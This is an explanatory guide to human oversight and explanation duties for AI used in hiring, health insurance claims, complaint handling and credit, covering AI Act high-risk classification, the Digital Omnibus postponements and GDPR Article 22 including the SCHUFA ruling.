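# Human oversight and explanation of AI decisions in hiring, insurance claims, complaints and credit

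## The four systems, the standards and the dates

Human oversight of AI decisions is the ability of assigned people to understand, monitor, disregard, override and stop an AI system in use. Explanation of AI decisions is the organisation's account, to the person concerned, of what part the system played and why the outcome went one way rather than the other. Lenders have scored borrowers by statistical formula for decades. Employers, insurers and banks now also use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, to rank job applicants, sort claims and summarise letters. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the main reason for regulating these uses. People often cannot find out why an AI system produced a prediction, so they cannot easily tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged, say, a job applicant.

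Two EU laws matter most here. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply and use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 regulates what organisations do with information about people. The United Kingdom and the United States have no national counterpart to the AI Act and rely mainly on laws about data, discrimination and credit.

### Four invented systems

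An employer receives 10,000 job applications and can interview 500 people. Software reads each CV and application form, compares them with the records of people the employer hired in the past, and ranks the applications by score. A recruiter reads the files at the top, strikes out the ones that look unsuitable and invites 500 people. The other 9,500 get a rejection, in most cases without anyone having opened their file. The software can misread an unusual CV layout or a foreign qualification. If managers used to pass over women with career breaks, software that imitates their choices will do the same. The recruiter reads only the files near the top, so cannot notice a strong candidate whom the software ranked 4,000th.

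A health insurer uses software for triage, the sorting of cases before anyone decides them. The software uses the claim form, the clinic's codes for the diagnosis and treatment, the doctor's notes and the terms of the policy to label each claim "pay" or "examine for refusal". The insurer pays every claim marked "pay" without a further check. A claims handler opens each claim marked "examine for refusal" and decides whether to pay it. The patient gets the money, waits longer for it or gets a refusal. A valid claim can go to the handler because a clerk typed the wrong treatment code, or because the model learned from old refusals that the insurer never corrected after patients won their appeals. It is unclear how closely the handler checks the claims the system sends.

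A bank uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, to summarise customer complaints. The model condenses a letter, an email or the transcript of a call into a few lines. A complaints officer reads the summary, decides how urgent the case is and whether the bank owes the customer anything, and writes the reply. If the model leaves out the customer's statement that somebody else made the payment, the officer may handle a report of fraud as a dispute about fees. The model can also add a detail that isn't in the original complaint. A faulty summary reads as smoothly as a good one, so the officer can't detect these errors from the summary alone.

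A lender computes a credit score from an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and refuses applicants who score below 570. A loan officer sees the score, signs each decision and may depart from the cut-off, but seldom does. An error may be in the data, for instance when a credit file confuses two people with the same name or still lists a debt the applicant has paid off. It may also be in the formula, if the lender fitted it to borrowers whose circumstances differed from the applicant's.

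### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A score is a number that represents a prediction, such as how likely an applicant is to repay. A threshold is the score at which a person is treated differently. The lender's threshold is fixed at 570, but the employer's is the score of the 500th-ranked CV, so it depends on who else applies. A CV that gets an interview against 2,000 rivals may not get one against 10,000.

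Any threshold produces two kinds of error, and moving it to reduce one usually increases the other. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. At a cut-off of 570, the lender refuses 150 people, of whom 60 would have defaulted and 90 would have repaid, and accepts the other 40 who will default. If it raises the cut-off to 600, it refuses 250 people, of whom 75 would have defaulted and 175 would have repaid. The higher cut-off avoids 15 bad loans but turns away 85 more people who would have repaid. No formula can determine whether that is a good exchange, so the lender has to decide, and someone there should be able to defend the decision.

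The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. The lender learns about its bad loans within a year or two, but it never learns that a refused applicant would have repaid. The employer has the same problem with the 9,500 people it rejects. At the insurer, mistaken payments tend to go unnoticed because no one reopens a claim marked "pay", while a patient with a valid claim may well protest a refusal. The bank's summaries involve no threshold, and their two errors are leaving something out and adding something that shouldn't be there.

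In each system, the reviewer, who sees the system's output on a case and can decide otherwise, is the last person able to stop an error before it reaches somebody. The reviewer may let the error through because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends. A handler who opens a file headed "examine for refusal" already has a reason to look for faults in it. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, expressly covers automation bias.

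### The four standards

Each system has to be lawful, explainable, monitored and answered for by a person. It is lawful if its design and use comply with every law that covers them, including anti-discrimination law, sector rules, the AI Act and the GDPR. It is explainable if the organisation can tell the person concerned, in terms they can follow, what part the system played in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome. It is monitored if somebody keeps measuring its results after launch and corrects problems. It is answered for by a person if a named individual has the authority to change or stop it and is accountable for its effects on people.

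A system can meet some of these standards and fail others. The lender might accurately explain a refusal that breaks discrimination law, and the insurer might have a named manager who never looks at the figures.

### The AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act's broad definition of an AI system covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. A credit score is a prediction, a ranking or a claims label is a recommendation, and a summary is content.

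Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If the employer buys its ranking tool, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A lender that builds and uses its own score is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. The provider defines the system's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and much of the classification depends on that purpose.

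The Commission's overview distinguishes four levels of risk. Nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace, pose an unacceptable risk and are illegal. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. They include safety components of certain products and the uses listed in Annex III, such as CV-sorting and credit scoring. Determining whether Annex III covers the claims tool and the complaint summariser requires a closer reading. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

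The Act is organised by these levels, as the contents list on the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. Chapter I contains the definitions and Chapter II the prohibitions. Chapter III covers high-risk systems. Its Section 1 classifies them, Section 2 sets requirements for the systems themselves, including human oversight, and Section 3 sets the duties of providers and deployers. Chapter IV covers transparency, and Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which, like the bank's language model, can serve many different tasks. Later chapters cover matters such as governance and monitoring after sale.

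Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is outside Chapter III but matters to all four groups of people. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with one category excepted. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must, on request, explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

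National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This would include a finished summariser that a bank buys from the company that made the underlying language model.

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes data about identifiable people, whether or not it uses AI. It requires a legal basis for the processing and gives people the right to be informed about it and to access their data. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when their effects are legal or similarly significant. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability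 or ability to do a job. The employer's ranking and the credit score are clearly profiling, but a summary that only condenses a letter may not be.

The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act, except where the Act has special rules on sensitive data for purposes such as checking for bias. Member states may keep or adopt laws on AI at work that favour workers more than the Act does, so employers also have to check national employment law.

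### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July. The lawmakers said that technical standards were late, that member states were late in setting up their authorities, and that keeping the date would have raised the cost of compliance without justification. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin once standards were available, or on a final date at the latest. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, reports that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. A provider therefore cannot count on further delay if the standards are late again.

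The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended articles give the following sequence.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight prohibitions, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for the rules then in application |
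| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools and credit scores |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

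Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the duties begin come under the Act only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. The prohibitions apply regardless. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, extends the exemption to every unit of the same "type and model", which leaves a large gap. If a software company lawfully sells one copy of a ranking tool in 2026, an employer could buy the same version, unchanged, in 2029, and neither would take on the high-risk duties. The wording exempts such systems from the Regulation as a whole, and so apparently from Article 86 as well as Chapter III.

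How much a provider may alter before losing the exemption is unclear. The recital refers to individual units, which suits machines better than software that engineers update every month, and it does not address changes such as retraining a model with new data. Orrick's summary uses the phrase "substantially modified", but the Act defines "substantial modification" separately, by reference to the provider's original conformity assessment and the intended purpose. Until courts or regulators settle whether the exemption uses the same test, a deployer that relies on it would benefit from keeping a dated record of each version and its changes.

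Public authorities do not get the permanent exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A city council that bought the employer's ranking tool in 2026 must therefore comply by then, while a private company with the same tool has no deadline. Systems that first come into use after 2 December 2027 do not get this extra time. One answer in the Commission's FAQ still gives different dates, 2 August 2026 for existing systems and 31 December 2030 for public authorities. The amended article takes precedence, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), also puts the 2030 deadline in August.

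Parts of the Act already apply to the four organisations. The employer may not use software that infers candidates' emotions from their faces or voices in a workplace setting, except for medical or safety reasons. All four must take measures to support AI literacy, meaning their staff's ability to understand and use AI properly. The European Commission had wanted to remove that duty from companies, according to its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) slides for member states, but lawmakers kept a weaker form that does not require anyone to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Enforcement of the literacy duty and the Act's prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Organisations may also now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under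 conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, because it lies outside Chapter III. At the proposal stage, the Commission explained in slides for member states that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right may apply formally but have no practical effect before then. The same reasoning holds under the final text. An applicant whom the ranking tool rejects in early 2027 therefore has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

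The supporting documents are not yet final. The *AI Act* tracker from the law firm Arendt records that the Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems until 23 July 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete before they start using one. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the duty begins on 2 December 2027.

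The GDPR may change as well. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, objected that a separate Commission proposal would replace Article 22's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with something weaker. EDRi's later analysis, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states no longer contained that change. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the Council and Parliament reach a deal and it takes effect, the current GDPR governs all four systems, including any that the AI Act exempts because of their age.

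## Deciding whether the AI Act treats the system as high-risk

The provider must classify its own system, using the test in Article 6 of the AI Act, before placing it on the market or putting it into service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed aid to applying the test and includes worked examples for the entries in Annex III. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

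The Commission had not adopted a final version of its May draft by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of 2026. Anyone who classifies a system now should record that they relied on the May draft and check the result against the final text.

### The test in order

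1. Does the software meet the Act's definition of an AI system?
2. What purpose does the provider give it?
3. Does Annex III list that purpose?
4. If so, does the system perform only one of the limited tasks that Article 6(3) exempts?
5. Does it profile people? If it does, no exemption is available.
6. Does it work together with other components towards a listed purpose? If it does, questions 3 to 5 apply to the combination.

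The Act's definition of an AI system leaves out some software that makes automatic decisions. A credit formula may fall outside it if staff set the points for each answer by hand, because software that only adds up those points does not infer anything.

The European Commission determines a system's intended purpose by reading all of the provider's documents together. Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant built on a language model, and its website shows a recruiter asking for the five best CVs. A clause in the terms of service against use in hiring does not keep the assistant out of the high-risk category, because the website promotes that use. A product can also be high-risk without such advertising. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, then under the draft, those uses count as part of the intended purpose,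 particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. If the provider clearly excludes hiring in every document and an employer still uses the assistant to rank CVs, the employer has changed the purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

Annex III names eight areas and a closed list of uses within each. A system whose purpose matches no entry falls outside Annex III, even if it can do serious harm. Five of the entries are relevant to hiring, insurance, complaints and credit.

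| Entry | Uses it covers |
|---|---|
| 4(a) | Recruiting or selecting people, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates |
| 5(a) | Evaluating, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming these |
| 5(b) | Evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, except to detect financial fraud |
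| 5(c) | Risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance |
| 8(a) | Helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts; similar uses in alternative dispute resolution |

### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

Under the European Commission's draft, only a system's intended purpose decides whether it falls under Annex III. An employer cannot take its ranking tool out of Annex III by arguing that the tool only advises and that a recruiter reads the files and sends the invitations. The recruiter's review does not change what the tool is for. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having oversight cannot also be a reason to leave the category.

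One of the draft's examples shows how little a formal review may achieve. A background-check tool rates job applicants as low, medium or high risk. Review is officially part of the procedure, but employers who hire in large numbers may drop the "high risk" group before anyone opens those files. The tool is high-risk under the Act because its output heavily influences who advances, even if it does not determine the final choice.

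Human involvement matters at a later step, when the provider claims an exemption. The work people do before and after the system runs can help show that the system's task is minor. The provider can't make a scoring tool's task minor by requiring somebody to check the scores.

### The four exemptions and their limits

Article 6(3) exempts systems from high-risk classification if they fall under an Annex III entry but do not materially influence the decision. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions to qualify, and the provider does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is low. Because the exemptions take protection away from people, the Commission wants providers to interpret them narrowly.

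| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for; detecting duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful"; scoring or ranking |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Clarifying the wording of a manager's finished promotion report | Replacing a finished decision with a substantially different one |
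| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks to find inconsistent ones | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparatory task | Finding general legal provisions and internal guidelines for a case handler | Evaluating the individual case or recommending an outcome |

Conditions (b) and (c) require a person to have finished the work before the system starts. Under (c), the system may then prompt someone to change the earlier decision, but only after proper human review. The reviewer must re-examine both the material behind the original decision and the discrepancy the system found, so a manager who only clicks "accept" on a list of anomalies does not meet the requirement. The system must also give information about the discrepancy in addition to flagging it.

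Profiling rules out all four exemptions. Since an AI system always processes data automatically, it profiles people if it uses personal data to evaluate something about them. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but predicting their reliability or their performance at work is. The people profiled need not be the applicants. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions loses exemption (c) because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An audit of past hiring that uses anonymised data and assesses no individual keeps the exemption.

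Profiling does not by itself make a system high-risk. A bank's marketing tool may sort customers by their likely behaviour and still fall outside point 5(b), as long as the bank does not use the result to assess their creditworthiness.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that seem low-risk on their own. If several components, including AI agents that act in sequence, together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system. The draft gives the example of a tool for judges with many similar cases that extracts the facts of a claim, searches for similar judgments and proposes text for the decision. The extraction step alone could count as preparatory, but it is high-risk as part of the whole. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or supply output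 that materially influences individual cases.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before launch and register the system in the EU database. The assessment must describe the system's intended purpose, identify the Annex III entry, and explain which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. A market surveillance authority may request the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages buyers to look up the system in the database. It would be sensible for an employer buying an "exempt" CV tool to ask for the assessment too, so that it can compare the stated purpose with its own plans.

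### Hiring tools: ranking, parsing and searching

The employer's ranking tool falls under point 4(a). The European Commission gives the example of an almost identical system that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores, a top five or labels such as "high fit", while recruiters keep the power to override it. Since the employer's tool also profiles applicants, no exemption applies.

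A CV parser, which extracts details such as degrees and employers from CVs and stores them in fields, may be exempt. The draft exempts a system that organises the CVs received for a vacancy in a database that recruiters can search. It also treats converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory, if the software attaches no value to the categories. The software is high-risk once it produces a suitability score, or a competence profile that affects who gets on the shortlist. The Commission calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites letter (d), the condition for preparatory tasks. A provider that relies on this example should state in its own assessment which condition it means.

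The boundary between high-risk and exempt tools is hard to draw when recruiters search for candidates. Another example in the draft is a high-risk tool that searches job boards and an agency's own CV database for people who match the recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and generates a shortlist. A recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database also gets a list of people, and anyone missing from it is unlikely to get an interview. The difference seems to be whether the software selects the candidates or only returns records that match a query. A search function that orders its results by "relevance" is hard to distinguish from a ranking, whatever the provider calls it.

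Even a plain parser can harm an applicant if it fails to recognise a foreign nursing qualification, because a search for qualified nurses will then miss that person. The Commission's view that such a database has no material impact on selection therefore depends on accurate parsing, and a provider should have test results that show this accuracy. If the employer's ranking tool takes its input from the parser, the two form one system and the exemption no longer applies.

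The draft exempts tools that schedule interviews, send acknowledgements or check a professional licence against an official register. It also exempts a program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, but treats one that chooses the required qualifications itself as high-risk, because those requirements help to determine who can succeed. It places software that candidates use to improve their own CVs outside point 4(a) altogether.

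### Credit scores, prices and fraud

The lender's score falls under point 5(b), which covers evaluating creditworthiness and establishing a credit score. The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet the obligation to pay. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and a credit agency's system counts even if another company uses the score to make the decision. Because the score is also profiling, no exemption is available, even if a loan officer signs the decision.

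The Commission reads point 5(b) as covering only access to essential services. It counts ordinary loans, mortgages, credit-card limits, housing, electricity and telecommunications as essential, but not premium credit cards, travel loans or borrowing to buy securities. This limit comes from the heading of point 5 and a recital, since the entry itself refers to creditworthiness without restricting it to essential services. A lender relying on the limit must show that its system serves only non-essential services. A model that scores applicants for both travel loans and mortgages is high-risk.

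To be high-risk, the system must also assess a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. Sole traders count, but a system that scores a small business using only business data does not evaluate a natural person. The Commission also excludes assessments of owners who back loans to their companies.

A system that only sets interest rates is outside point 5(b), even if it uses a credit score as input, while one that assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in a single process is inside. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the rule on linked components. If the lender stops refusing people who score below 570 and instead offers them loans at 29%, using a second program that turns the score into a rate, some will be unable to accept, and for them the rate has much the same effect as a refusal. The scoring model remains high-risk either way. Whether the pricing program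 is also high-risk depends on whether the two count as one system, which the Commission leaves to a case-by-case assessment. A lender that runs both as a single automatic process would have difficulty arguing that they are separate systems.

Point 5(b) expressly excepts only systems whose main intended use is detecting fraud, such as software that looks for forged payslips or altered identity documents. Such a tool stays outside point 5(b) even if the lender later uses its findings in the credit assessment. The exception does not cover a credit model that also flags suspicious applications. Anti-money-laundering software has no express exception, but it falls outside point 5(b) unless the provider also intends it for credit assessment and links the two functions.

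### Health insurance claims

The insurer's triage tool is the hardest of the four to classify. The European Commission lists claims management as outside point 5(c). It reasons that systems that check whether a claim is valid under the policy, or calculate the payment, do not assess risk or set prices, "even though their outcome might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance". On this basis, the tool that labels claims "pay" or "examine for refusal" is not high-risk.

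The same draft, however, defines risk assessment broadly, as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to "offer, deny, revoke or deliver" health or life insurance services, including full or partial coverage. Health insurers deliver their service largely by paying claims, so a label that makes refusal of a claim more likely could be a step in deciding whether to deliver it. The Commission also accepts that an assessment may justify the high-risk classification because it affects the performance of an insurance contract.

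The two passages are compatible if the test is whether a tool builds a "risk profile". The claims exclusion is fairly secure for a tool that compares a treatment code with the policy terms, because that tool evaluates the claim. It is doubtful for a tool that uses a patient's age, diagnoses and past claims to estimate how expensive or suspicious that patient is likely to be, because that tool evaluates the person. The exclusion should not apply to a tool that searches doctors' notes for an illness the patient failed to declare and then recommends cancelling the policy, because the definition expressly includes revoking cover. Nor should it apply to a claims score that the insurer also uses to set next year's premium.

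The insurer in the example may not know which kind of tool it has. Its model reads doctors' notes and was trained on past refusals, so it may have learned that patients with certain chronic illnesses tend to be refused. To rely on the exclusion, the provider should find out what the labels depend on and record the result. Its instructions should also state that insurers must not use the output for underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to insure someone). If the exclusion holds, Article 14 on human oversight and the right to an explanation in Article 86 do not apply to the tool, but the GDPR and insurance law still do.

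Whether a system is high-risk may also depend on which institution pays. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting on their behalf, use to decide on healthcare and sickness benefits. One example in the draft closely resembles the insurer's triage. A system assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth, and a case handler decides whether to forward them. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because the first assessment is a decisive step towards access to care. A public health fund and a private insurer could therefore buy the same software, and only the fund's use would be high-risk. A private company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates the work to it, but not merely because a law requires the company to do something.

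A public authority's system that flags sickness-benefit applications for investigation is high-risk even if a person then decides whether there was fraud, because the flag alone can delay or suspend the benefit. By contrast, an insurer's fraud tool falls outside the high-risk category, but only if it is a separate system. An insurer's pricing system stays high-risk even if it includes a fraud feature, because point 5(c), unlike 5(b), has no fraud exception.

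### Complaints, appeals and dispute resolution

The bank's complaint summariser is outside Annex III in its ordinary use. The European Commission says point 5(b) does not cover tools for managing complaints about decisions on loans or on health and life insurance, provided they do not evaluate creditworthiness or establish a credit score. No Annex III entry covers complaints about fees or disputed payments.

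If the summary ends with a recommendation, such as refunding a €40 fee, the system still matches no entry in Annex III. The limits on preparatory tasks only matter for systems that Annex III covers. But if a customer complains about a refused loan and the system reads a new payslip and recommends approval, it has evaluated the customer's creditworthiness and falls under point 5(b).

If a public office uses a summariser on appeals against refused housing benefit, the tool falls under point 5(a), which includes evaluations of eligibility that follow a preliminary decision. It therefore needs an exemption to avoid being classed as high-risk. The closest example in the draft is a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. That system is exempt because it only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before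 deciding. The handler's review therefore affects the classification. The housing benefit summariser would lose the exemption if it recommended allowing or rejecting the appeal, or if it answered the handler's legal questions about the individual case.

The exemption for summaries is generous. The draft treats labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" as a value judgement that goes beyond a procedural task, but summarising involves a similar choice about which facts to keep. The exemption is defensible because staff must review the underlying reports. If the office sets a target of 60 appeals a day, staff may read only the summaries, and the system would then no longer be used under the conditions the provider described.

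The Commission is stricter about courts. It puts a plain transcript of a hearing outside point 8(a), but says this could change if an AI system then summarised or selected the key arguments. Point 8(a) also covers alternative dispute resolution, in which an impartial body, such as an arbitrator, ombudsman or complaints board, settles a dispute out of court. A bank's own complaints department does not fit this description because it is a party to the dispute.

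For these bodies, the entry applies only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A decision that binds one side is enough, such as an ombudsman's ruling that the bank must follow but the customer may reject. Non-binding recommendations and voluntary settlements do not count, although the parties can sometimes make a mediated agreement enforceable through a court. One body may produce several kinds of outcome, and their effects depend on national law, so a software company can't classify its product from the word "ombudsman" alone. The bank uses its summariser only to condense letters, but the product has a high-risk purpose if the company also markets it to an ombudsman whose rulings bind banks and advertises that it identifies the legal issues and suggests how to resolve them.

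## Deciding whether a person or the machine takes the decision

The AI Act classifies a ranking tool the same way whether or not a recruiter checks its output. The recruiter's role matters much more under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation therefore has to work out whether a person or the tool made each decision, and the answer can differ between two applicants for the same job.

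### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if the person affected never objects. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the court identified three conditions, all of which must hold:

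1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. A recital names two clear cases: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Most of the 9,500 people the employer rejects fall under the second. The recruiter's reading counts as human involvement only for applicants whose files the recruiter opened.

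Some automatic steps are not decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Software that rejects a payment card the business has chosen not to accept only applies a rule that a person made. But a lettings platform makes its own judgement when it blocks a tenant after analysing their payment behaviour and their ratings from past landlords. On this reasoning, the lender can't claim that its managers took every decision by fixing the threshold at 570, because the software still evaluates each applicant to produce the score.

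Refusing someone a job, a loan or an insurance payment will usually meet the third condition. The ICO's list of interests to consider includes creditworthiness, insurance, recruitment and access to healthcare. If an organisation can't tell which people a decision will affect seriously, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

An organisation may take such decisions without human involvement only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person affected, EU or national law authorises it, or that person has given explicit consent. When relying on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself provide these rights. The CJEU also expects such a law to require sound statistical methods and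 measures against errors and discrimination.

The employer would probably rely on the contract ground and argue that nobody could read 10,000 applications. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or roughly a month for five recruiters, so the argument is partly about cost. Explicit consent is a weak alternative, since applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

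The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes health data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 covers beneficial effects as well as harmful ones, and paying a claim arguably has legal effects for the patient. If it does, the insurer needs explicit consent or such a law to pay claims automatically based on diagnosis codes.

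### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers took the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

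*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the SCHUFA case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The court held that a score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. It found all three conditions met: a score fits the broad meaning of "decision", SCHUFA's scoring was automatic profiling, and the score affected people significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low one led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The decision thus took place at SCHUFA, before bank staff considered the application. Their later actions mattered only as evidence of how much weight the score carried.

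The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the bank generally could not do so because it lacks that information. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

Article 22 now applies to the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency needs one of the three grounds, and the contract ground is awkward because the agency usually has no contract with the borrower. German law sets conditions for using credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the law covers producing them. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to that court to decide whether a German exemption applies. The CJEU had already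 ruled that national law may not authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles or lacks a legal basis. When it announced the ruling, the CJEU noted that its interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

A lender that follows the score in almost all cases clearly relies on it "strongly". The court gave no figure, so it is unclear whether the same is true of a lender that departs from the score in, say, a fifth of cases, or uses it as one factor among several. An agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use its scores, so it has good reason to ask them how often they grant loans to people with low scores.

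The same reasoning can apply to companies that rank job applicants. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often do preparatory work for decisions. But a software company is not automatically in SCHUFA's position. SCHUFA was a controller, an organisation that determines why and how it processes personal data, and it sent its scores to other controllers. A company that only runs the ranking tool on the employer's instructions is normally a processor, and Article 22 then applies to the employer. A company that builds its own profiles of candidates and sells the scores to many employers is much closer to SCHUFA. If those employers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the company itself needs a ground under Article 22 and must offer human intervention.

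The lender in the example produces its own score, so no information is lost between two companies. That removes one of the CJEU's reasons, but the court's broad meaning of "decision" still covers the score. The lender could argue that the real decision is the refusal the loan officer signs. It would then have to show that the officer's role is meaningful, which is difficult if the officer sees only the score and rarely departs from the cut-off.

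### What makes human involvement meaningful

The word "solely" in Article 22 has long been a concern, as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. Read literally, it would exclude a decision from Article 22 if a person had any contact with the case. UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's draft guidance on this test does not bind organisations in the EU, but its criteria are useful there too.

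The ICO expects the reviewer to assess the decision while it can still be changed. The reviewer needs the authority to change it and enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. They must also consider the data relevant to the case. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so if a manager checks one rejection in 20, the other 19 remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its later decisions.

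A decision is still solely automated if a person reviews it only after an appeal. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats this as solely automated. The appeal can be one of the safeguards the bank must provide, but it does not mean that a person took the original decision. The ICO also wants organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers may be unable to explain or challenge a complex profile.

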